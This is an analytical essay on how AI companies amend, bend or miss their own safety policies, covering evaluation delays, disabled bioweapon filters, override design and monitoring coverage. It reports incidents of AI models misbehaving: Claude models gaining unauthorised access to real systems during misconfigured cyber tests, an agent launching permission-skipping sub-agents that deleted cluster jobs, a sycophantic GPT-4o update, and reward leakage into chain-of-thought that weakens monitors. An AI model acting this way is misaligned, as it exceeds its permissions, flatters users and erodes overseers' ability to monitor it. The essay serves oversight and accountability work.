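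Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to restructure the RSP "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic deserves credit for this openness, but it also largely answers the main question of the test, because it shows that the company foresaw decisions that might fail the old rule and changed the rule first.

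The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain in an affirmative case how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but the decision may have been close, since the company added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later, on the same day that Anthropic began using a stronger model, Claude Mythos, internally. The old requirement might not have stopped anything, since Anthropic was already writing reports on sabotage risk voluntarily, but the company removed it while finding it hard to say that the requirement didn't apply.

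GovAI's reviewers disliked the update at first but came to accept it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the commitment and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

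That conclusion is partly persuasive, but Anthropic had other options. GovAI itself suggests that the company could have required its Board to approve models above a certain capability level. This would have been a small burden and kept some of the old restraint. Critics also complain that Anthropic benefited for years from a commitment that sounded firmer than it was. GovAI largely accepts the reasons for the change but agrees that the company failed to correct that impression.

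Even after Anthropic dropped the commitment, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Under version 2.2, an outsider could have asked whether the company was obliged to pause, but in most circumstances Anthropic may now pause or proceed as it judges best.

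### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception for rivals into its Preparedness Framework, so it can lower its safeguards without amending anything. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

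1. OpenAI judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

An exception like this has an advantage over an amendment made under pressure, because OpenAI published the conditions before it knew which model they would apply to, and it can't use the clause without saying so.

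The third condition still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose a rival's filter stops 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 95%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. If every developer adopted the clause, they could all lower their safeguards toward the level of the least careful company, though not below it. The first condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Anthropic's rule for a similar argument at least requires the consent of its Board and its trust.

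### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has defined its threshold for AI that automates AI research in three ways since February 2026. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI's abilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a ninefold yearly gain from more computing power and better algorithms. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

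The July wording, in version 3.4, settled a harder case. To meet the threshold, the pace of AI progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Suppose AI progressed at 10 units a year before AI tools mattered, would now have slowed to 5 without them, and stays at 10 with them. The tools have doubled the expected pace, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue.

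This amendment took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report assessed models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from the private report's figures, which is close to the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

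A change of definition one week before such a close call deserves suspicion. But on November 10, as Zinner reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the July amendment was meant to avoid that admission, it worked for only four months. The admission also has milder consequences for Anthropic than it might have had under the old policy. It leads to plans for more security research and closer monitoring of AI development, and it can trigger an outside review, but it doesn't automatically stop the work.

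### When did the 30 days begin for Claude Mythos?

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7, 42 days later, it announced the model, with access for selected organisations but not the general public, and published an analysis of its alignment risks. Some readers of the RSP argued that the company had missed a 30-day deadline.

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks "within 30 days of determining" that the model was in scope. A model was in scope if Anthropic determined that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". The 30 days therefore ran from the company's own determination, not from its first use of the model. If Anthropic made that determination on February 24, the discussion was due on March 26 and came 12 days late. If it made the determination on or after March 8,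 the discussion was on time, and if it never made one, this clause did not require a discussion.

The policy set no deadline for deciding whether a model was risky. A company could use a model for a year before deciding it was risky, and still have another 30 days.

The readers also disagreed over whether Mythos was in scope. Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Such a risk isn't "significant" if the word means large in absolute terms, but it probably is if the word means noticeably greater than the risk from public models. Anthropic reworded the comparison on April 2, but a deadline counted from February 24 would already have passed.

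The critics had a better argument about outside access. The policy required Anthropic to provide a discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, with no 30-day allowance. Some partner companies had been using Mythos for weeks before April 7. Anthropic's own documents appeared to treat the limited April release as triggering this duty, and it is hard to see why access for some 40 additional organisations would count when the partners' earlier access did not. But the policy didn't define public deployment, and in ordinary English a release to a few chosen companies isn't public, so the case for a violation is plausible but not conclusive.

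Anthropic has since rewritten the clause on internal models:

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the 30 days | Anthropic's determination | Anthropic's determination |
| Deadline for the determination | None | None |
| Which risks count | Those from any of the RSP's capability thresholds | Those from misalignment in high-stakes settings or automated research |
| How great they must be | "Significant", beyond those of public models | "Significantly" greater than those of all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |

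The new wording makes clear that the comparison matters, so Anthropic could no longer argue that a risk was too low in absolute terms to count. But the clause is also narrower in one respect, because an internal model's ability to help make weapons no longer triggers it. The company also still decides when the time limit starts to run. There would be much less room for dispute if the duty ran from the first day of internal use.

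### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the group also alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

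OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. OpenAI had no direct test of that ability, but indirect tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked it. OpenAI also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it.

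OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to misuse its hacking skills. But the company settled the ambiguity in its own favour for a model it wanted to release. If it had clarified the wording first, the public could have judged the amendment before the launch. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's confidence in its own reading establishes whether the company broke the law.

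### Is updating a policy different from violating it?

Anthropic calls the RSP a "living document", and there is a good case for distinguishing updates from violations. A company that amends its policy tells people what has changed, while one that violates it lets them go on believing something false about its conduct. Anthropic has to record each change in a changelog, and it devoted part of its August Risk Report to the changes since the previous one. Without amendments, a company with a bad rule would have to obey it or break it. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's revisions because it doesn't expect today's frameworks to remain adequate.

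A company's commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it. If the company can amend the commitment then, it has promised only to behave a certain way until it announces otherwise. Anthropic must publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the date the version takes effect, so it can announce a looser rule and rely on it the same day. A legislature can also repeal its own laws, but it usually has less to gain from a particular repeal than a company has from releasing its own product.

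Whether an amendment is as bad as a violation depends on what an outsider wants to predict. A violation is much worse news for someone who wants to know whether Anthropic will follow the current text this week, but an amendment that removes a safeguard is just as bad for someone who wants to know whether it will still be in place next year. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view of safety frameworks, which he treats as serious but no longer literal. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold.

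If looser rules applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, a company could still revise its rules as it learned, but it would be much less able to avoid a rule by loosening it. Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old standard unless Anthropic granted it a waiver and disclosed it.

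## Late, shortened and missing evaluations

A company can also leave a safety rule in place and fail to follow it. The documented cases range from an evaluation that finished three days late to biology filters that were off for eleven months. In some cases the company has admitted what happened, while in others the evidence comes from unnamed employees who talked to reporters or from critics with no inside access. An admission is good evidence that something went wrong, although the company still chooses how to explain it.

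The most serious admissions are recent, and most of them come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

### Filters and monitors that were off

Anthropic released its first models with filters against bioweapons content in May 2025. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers, so 133 million exchanges went unfiltered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a bioweapon.

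Nobody seems to have decided to waive the filters for contractors. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. Someone who reads only the list of flags can't tell a filter that finds nothing from one that isn't running. If a manager had formally approved the waiver, there would at least have been a decision to review, and perhaps an end date.

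Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been useful for both harmless and harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but the finding depends on one model's ability to recognise dangerous biology, since staff read very little that the model hadn't flagged.

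Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the filters were still off, and the report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". The executives who approved the report could hardly have caught the mistake by reading it more carefully. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

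In one such issue, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents in the mode that skips permission prompts, and nobody was monitoring those either. One of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, points out that the deletion was how anyone found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

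The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the prompts, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The immediate cause was an instruction that nobody had revisited, so this case, too, looks more like neglect than a decision to escape oversight, though without a record nobody can rule out a worse explanation.

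### Cybersecurity tests on the open internet

An evaluation can also run on schedule but under the wrong conditions. In the tests where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and had a live connection.

Anthropic was slow to notice the incidents. In a commentary on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz observes that they came to light only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and announced them on July 30. The search, which used an AI agent to save time, missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident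 in it. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, although it again relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

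Routine monitoring had little chance of catching these incidents. According to the cybersecurity blog's commentary, they all occurred in a category of traffic that Anthropic's main monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of sampling an incident confined to a single transcript, and only about a 2% chance of sampling at least one of ten suspicious transcripts.

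The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Anthropic was still responsible for knowing what its models were connected to, especially because it had removed their cyber safeguards for the tests.

### When the tests run out

Some evaluations go missing because they have become too easy for the models. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this had happened to most of the tests behind Anthropic's February 2026 judgment on automated research. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

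Asking the staff was sensible, since they use the model every day and know what an entry-level researcher does. But in a survey of 16 people, one changed answer moves the result by more than six percentage points, and the respondents work for the company whose product they were judging. Anthropic's rule still required a judgment when its tests could no longer supply most of the evidence, so the company didn't skip a test that it could easily have run.

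By August, Anthropic had a stronger system called Model 2, which it used internally and did not plan to release. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release. Anthropic reviewed it before internal use, but over a much shorter period and mostly through discussions among the people most concerned. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model, saved during training. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 in a few places with better controls.

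This probably doesn't breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves Anthropic much freedom over internal models. It is still an odd way to divide the effort if the danger is automated research. Skipping some misuse tests is reasonable for a model that stays inside the company, because outsiders can't use it to make a weapon. But Model 2 got the shorter review for research inside Anthropic, where it could speed up AI development or sabotage safety work. On an internal benchmark that tests whether models can find the root causes of problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of the problems, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

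Researchers learn a lot about a model by using it under supervision, and a long review of every internal model would delay that. Starting with a limited internal release is a reasonable compromise if the full tests follow soon afterwards, before the model is used across the company.

Mistakes in training can also weaken later tests, even when no test is skipped. Anthropic's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works best if training never rewards the model for how that reasoning looks, because the model may otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic found that the software calculating rewards had accidentally had access to the reasoning of several recent models. It estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The company had previously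 believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. The leaks made tests that depend on a model's stated reasoning less trustworthy.

### Anthropic's four shortfalls of 2024

The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 look small next to these cases. The company reviewed its first year under the RSP, found four places where it had not met the letter of the policy, and listed them on its policy page when it published version 2.0.

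| What the first policy required | What Anthropic did | How it resolved the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months and clarified how to count it |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, which the policy arguably had to be amended to change | Used different tasks without amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity |
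| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Left some basic techniques out of some evaluations | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests that leave a sixfold safety buffer | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the buffer | Changed the policy to reflect what its methods could show |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It doesn't say who made each decision, but it explains most of the reasons. For example, the three extra days let its teams improve the evaluations.

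Three of the four remedies changed or clarified the rule, and the fourth, for missing techniques, changed only what staff did. The first is the most striking, because Anthropic gave itself three more months after missing a deadline by three days.

The change of tasks is easier to defend. The policy referred to tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic thought its new tasks better measured whether a model could do such work. A company that finds a better test should use it. Anthropic could also have run the old test, which would have shown whether the model's result depended on the switch.

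The missing techniques may have been the most important of the four, because they can change a result a great deal. One of them, best-of-N sampling, lets a model try a task several times and keeps the best attempt. Suppose Heron, the invented model with a 60% limit on its biology test, has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a single try. If it gets five independent tries at each problem and can tell which answer is right, it will solve about 83% of them (1 − 0.7⁵) and fail badly on a test it would have passed comfortably with one try. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report and believed that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

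The buffer was a promise of early warning: a test was supposed to show that a model would remain below a dangerous threshold even after a sixfold increase in the effective computing power used to train it. Anthropic's methods couldn't show this, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It had little choice but to change the rule, unless perhaps it slowed down until it could meet it. But Anthropic had set the sixfold figure itself a year earlier, and readers could reasonably have assumed that it knew how to show that a model satisfied it.

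### OpenAI: a skipped approval and hurried tests

The best-documented case of a skipped approval involves Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. In 2022, the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but after the article appeared it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

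It is rare for a company to confirm an outside allegation, as happened here. It is less clear who decided to go ahead. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's directors had not known about the missing approval. One of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Microsoft's test was small, and early approval might well have been a formality, but OpenAI's directors could not insist on an approval they didn't know was missing.

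In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, based on interviews, that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. An unnamed employee said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team confirmed the tight schedule but said the tests were complete and sufficient.

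The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. Setting the date first is the bigger problem. If a test had given an ambiguous result on the sixth day, the team would have had to investigate it in one day or ask the leaders to cancel an announced event.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, but some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 under its own name, had access for about three weeks.

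Automation can explain part of the difference. A computer can ask a model 10,000 biology questions in an afternoon, so that test doesn't need a month. But automation can't shorten every test. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, evaluators have to recruit novices and wait for the experiments to finish. A fair comparison would therefore focus more on which slow tests OpenAI still ran than on the total number of days.

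### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily and sometimes encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of its mistakes on May 2.

The automated evaluations had looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company released the new version on the basis of the positive results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

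Managers accepted a warning and proceeded, which was probably not a violation because no written rule required OpenAI to stop. The favourable user trial deserved less weight than it got. Many people enjoy flattery at first, so a sycophantic model will tend to score well in a trial that measures approval because of the same fault the testers had noticed.

OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even with only qualitative evidence. It also promised to consider inviting some users to try updates early. Unlike Anthropic after its missed deadline, OpenAI responded by making its procedure stricter.

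### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, until April 16. Google had told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The card was brief, and outside experts complained that it contained little information about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

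Google called the Gemini release "experimental", but it had made the model widely available, and the label did not change the risks to the public. A three-week delay would have been easy to excuse if only a few hundred invited developers had been using the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took longer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no safety report, and published a model card six weeks later, on August 20. In the meantime, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission, and one called it reckless. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before the release.

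If Hendrycks was right, xAI had done the tests and only the report was late. The same may be true of Google. A late report is a lesser fault than a missing test, because the company's managers could still have acted on the results. Outsiders could not easily tell which had happened, because they had no results to examine while people were already using the models.

Sometimes a company withholds a model from an outside tester. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Such testing is voluntary in Britain, so Anthropic was free to refuse, but the refusal removed a check by people who don't report to its executives. The review of the August Risk Report by Jurkovic and colleagues did not fully replace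 that check, because it was based only on the company's internal report and was, by their own description, relatively lightweight.

### Why the company that discloses most can look the worst

Nobody can count all the lapses at these companies. The number the public sees depends on how many happen, what share the company finds, and what share of those it publishes. Anthropic therefore may not be the most careless company here, even though it takes up more than half of this record.

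Suppose one company has 20 lapses in a year, finds 80% of them and publishes all it finds. Another has 60, finds 20% and publishes a quarter of what it finds. The public sees 16 lapses at the first company and 3 at the second, although the second had three times as many. This is a selection effect, because the lapses that become public are not a representative sample of those that occurred.

The cybersecurity incidents are a small example. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because the company searched more thoroughly, and its conduct in January was the same either way. If it had stopped after the first search, its record would look slightly better today. A company that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to report.

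Disclosure can also bring a company more scrutiny. After the July announcement, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded more information from Anthropic. His office then sent a follow-up letter saying the answers were incomplete. It asked, among other things, which models the 141,006 test runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These are good questions, and the fourth incident showed why the last one was needed. But a lawyer at another company might conclude from the exchange that it is safer not to search for incidents.

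Still, disclosure doesn't prove good conduct. A company could publish minor embarrassments and hold back the worst ones, and the August report does leave out at least one incident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked Claude to review the draft, and Claude judged the omitted incident to be among the most informative about how well the models were aligned and thought Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Mowshowitz takes the disclosures as modestly good news if they are representative of what went wrong. The conclusion reverses if Anthropic has many more incidents like these, or much worse ones. That reading seems right, but outsiders can't check whether the disclosures are representative.

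Press reports also have a selection effect. Reporters follow OpenAI closely, and it has had several public quarrels with former employees, so its hurried tests are more likely to be reported than those of a company that gets less attention. By contrast, anyone can see when a model has been released without its documentation, so Google's and xAI's delays are easy to establish. Those delays are weak evidence of how well either company tests in private.

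Comparing what companies say about the same problem is therefore more useful than counting their lapses. Anthropic said it was disclosing its failures partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Before August 2026, a company might have said nothing about its contractors' access because it hadn't thought of it. Every developer has now been warned, so continued silence is harder to excuse, and any of them could end it by reporting what it searched and what it found.

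## When setting a check aside is justified

Companies and engineers sometimes have good reasons to set a check aside. Tests can be faulty, monitors can block urgent repairs, and rule writers can't foresee every case. Defenders of exceptions add that people who have no lawful way around a bad rule will break it quietly. These arguments are all at least partly true, but most of them support a much narrower power than the companies have given themselves.

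### The case for exceptions

A test of dangerous abilities can be wrong in either direction. If Heron, the invented model, saw the questions of its biology test during training, its score of 65% overstates its skill. If eight of the hundred answers in the key are wrong, the score probably understates it. Managers who want to release the model have a reason to look hard for leaked questions and little reason to check the key.

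Repeating only the tests that a model fails causes a similar bias. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release but passes a noisy test one time in four. If the managers may rerun a failed test twice, the model has a 58% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.75³).

A faulty test is a good reason to repair the test and run it again, whether or not the model passed, but not to act as if the model had passed. For models that may underperform on purpose, OpenAI proposes a better default, which is for staff to either draw out the model's real ability or use a cautious upper estimate of its score.

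Urgent repairs are a stronger reason to allow overrides. The system that controls who may log in can break and lock out the engineers who could fix it. An AI monitor can also block a repair. Suppose a bad update is spreading damaged records through a customer database, and the monitor stops the engineers from deleting them because mass deletion looks like sabotage. Somebody needs the power to let the deletion through.

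But many emergencies call for cutting off access, which rarely requires bypassing a check. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, The Next Web reports.

Some exceptions are part of the checking itself. To find out what a model could do if misused, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, so a vaccine laboratory might get answers that the public can't. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described vetting such users for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work, and called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning a second protection that makes up for weakening the first.

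These exceptions are the easiest to defend, because the company decides on them in advance and replaces some of what it removes. They can still go wrong, as the cybersecurity tests on the open internet did. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

Even if no framework covers every case, that doesn't by itself justify letting the overseen party decide the ones it misses. Many of these cases are easy to foresee, such as late tests, rival model releases, and broken filters. A company can write down how it will handle them before it knows which launch the answer will affect.

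Mowshowitz argues that if companies could never make their rules more lenient, the rules could never be strict. That seems right. But he also wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he thinks companies should sometimes accept real losses from a rule they now think is dumb.

The claim about quiet rule-breaking is plausible enough, and it fits GovAI's preference for honesty over commitments that a company won't follow. But it is hard to test, because successful quiet rule-breaking leaves little evidence. A company can also keep quiet about exceptions its rules allow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's February rewrite, notes that readers could easily see the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been able to revise it. A duty to announce each exception would prevent this, and a company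 can adopt it without making exceptions easier to get.

### Break-glass access

Security engineers call an emergency override "break-glass" access, after the fire alarms that people set off by breaking a small pane of glass. Anyone can break the glass, but others will notice. Hospitals are the standard example. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need a medical record that the doctor normally can't open, and US health-data rules require a procedure for getting electronic records in an emergency.

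The US standards agency NIST lists an "audited override" in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An organisation using this control specifies who may override its automatic access controls and under what conditions, and it audits each use. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Adkins, Beyer, Blankinship and colleagues at Google, advises restricting break-glass access to very few people, monitoring every use closely, and testing it regularly so that faults are found before an emergency.

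A well-designed emergency override usually meets five conditions:

1. The user states the grounds.
2. A named person with no stake in the result approves it.
3. It ends automatically at a set time.
4. The system keeps a record that the user cannot alter.
5. Somebody else reviews the use afterwards.

Stating the grounds for setting a check aside gives a reviewer something to dispute, provided the grounds are specific. A reviewer could find that "the login service has been down since 2:10 and the fix is on a server behind it" is false, whereas "urgent business need" fits almost any case.

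An approver without a stake in the decision may be hard to find at three in the morning. Hospitals often let the doctor act first and justify it later, so they rely mostly on the record and the later review as safeguards. This is reasonable when the likely misuse is snooping and the hospital can discipline anyone who does it. It is much less reasonable when nobody can undo the act, as with publishing a model's weights.

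With a time limit, a filter that engineers switch off for a four-hour repair comes back on by itself, even if they forget about it. The override must not also switch off the record, as happened with Anthropic's biology filters for contractors.

AI companies already apply many of these conditions to their most valuable property. Anthropic's 2024 plans for protecting model weights included temporary access with as few permissions as possible, a written justification, an employee's approval and a prompt on a hardware security device. OpenAI's framework calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and lists an "uneditable database" of agents' actions as a possible safeguard. An engineer who wants temporary access to the weights may therefore face stricter conditions than an executive who wants to depart from a safety procedure.

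A company should also count how often people use the override. If they use it every week, either the rule is bad or they have stopped taking it seriously. In both cases, someone should review the rule before granting the next exception.

### Stopping or carrying on without a check

A check can be unavailable even though nobody has set it aside, for example because the reviewing program is down or an advisory group has not finished its work. Engineers say a system "fails closed" if it then stops, and "fails open" if it carries on. In a power cut, a bank vault should fail closed and stay locked, while a fire exit should fail open.

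Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions a day, one of which would do serious damage, and the program that reviews them is down 1% of the time. If the system keeps running during outages, about 100 actions a day go unreviewed. Even if the reviewer catches everything while it is running, a damaging action gets through about once every 100 days. If the system stops during outages, those 100 actions have to wait, and 99 or 100 of them are harmless.

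If each blocked action costs $5 in lost time, stopping is worthwhile when a damaging action costs more than $50,000 on average. An agent that only reads public web pages could probably carry on, but one that can delete a company's customer records should stop.

This calculation assumes that outages happen at random, which may make carrying on without the check look better than it is. Systems tend to fail when they are overloaded or when something unusual is happening, and harmful mistakes may be more likely at those times too. Carrying on also makes an outage less noticeable, because nobody complains when the work is going smoothly.

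If an unreliable reviewer halts work every afternoon, users will look for a mode without one, and the company may end up with less oversight than if it had let low-risk actions through. Designers can reduce this problem by stopping only actions that would be hard to reverse.

OpenAI's framework contains both designs. The company must halt development at a Critical threshold if a safeguard is missing, so it bears the consequences itself. But leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which may leave the public to bear the consequences of a missing review.

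### Anthropic's deviation clause and OpenAI's fast track

Section 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company either to keep its practice consistent with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. A reported deviation is therefore not a violation.

OpenAI's fast track, the urgent SAG review for rapidly developing risks, can apply when staff learn something new about a model's safety.

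| Condition | Anthropic's deviation clause | OpenAI's fast track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated grounds | None required in advance | A rapidly developing risk of severe harm |
| Approver without a stake | No approver named | The SAG still reviews the report, but leadership decides |
| Time limit | None | No deadline for the urgent review |
| Record | Anthropic tracks deviations it considers noteworthy | OpenAI documents relevant reports to the SAG and the group's reasoning |
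| Later review | A later Risk Report discusses the deviation and its effect on risk | None specific to the fast track |

The deviation clause sensibly lets Anthropic change its safeguards between reports. A company shouldn't need its trustees' permission to improve a filter. The duty to report even temporary deviations is also worth having.

But the clause doesn't distinguish between improving a filter and switching it off. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk. It explicitly contrasts these with temporary changes, but doesn't define "temporary". Anthropic could switch off a filter for three weeks, raising the risk considerably, and still comply with the clause by reporting it later.

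Disclosure under this clause could come seven months after a deviation. The August 2026 Risk Report appeared on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15. If Anthropic had switched off a safeguard on July 16, the clause would ordinarily have required disclosure in the next report, which can appear as late as mid-February 2027. For deviations that turn a safeguard off, the company could add a named approver, an end date and prompt notice to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This should add little work unless such deviations are common, in which case the trustees ought to know.

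OpenAI's fast track speeds up the review without removing it, so it isn't really an override. It also responds to a growing danger rather than a launch date. Its main gap is that OpenAI doesn't specify what happens to the model during the review. If staff discover that a model already in use is more dangerous than they thought, leadership and the SAG's chair should react at once, but nothing requires them to withdraw the model before the review is done.

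The real override in OpenAI's framework is leadership's power to decide without the SAG. Leadership can use it without an emergency or stated grounds, and the power doesn't expire. The Board can still reverse the decision, but OpenAI's promise to document the SAG's reasoning helps little when the SAG took no part.

### Six waivers before Challenger

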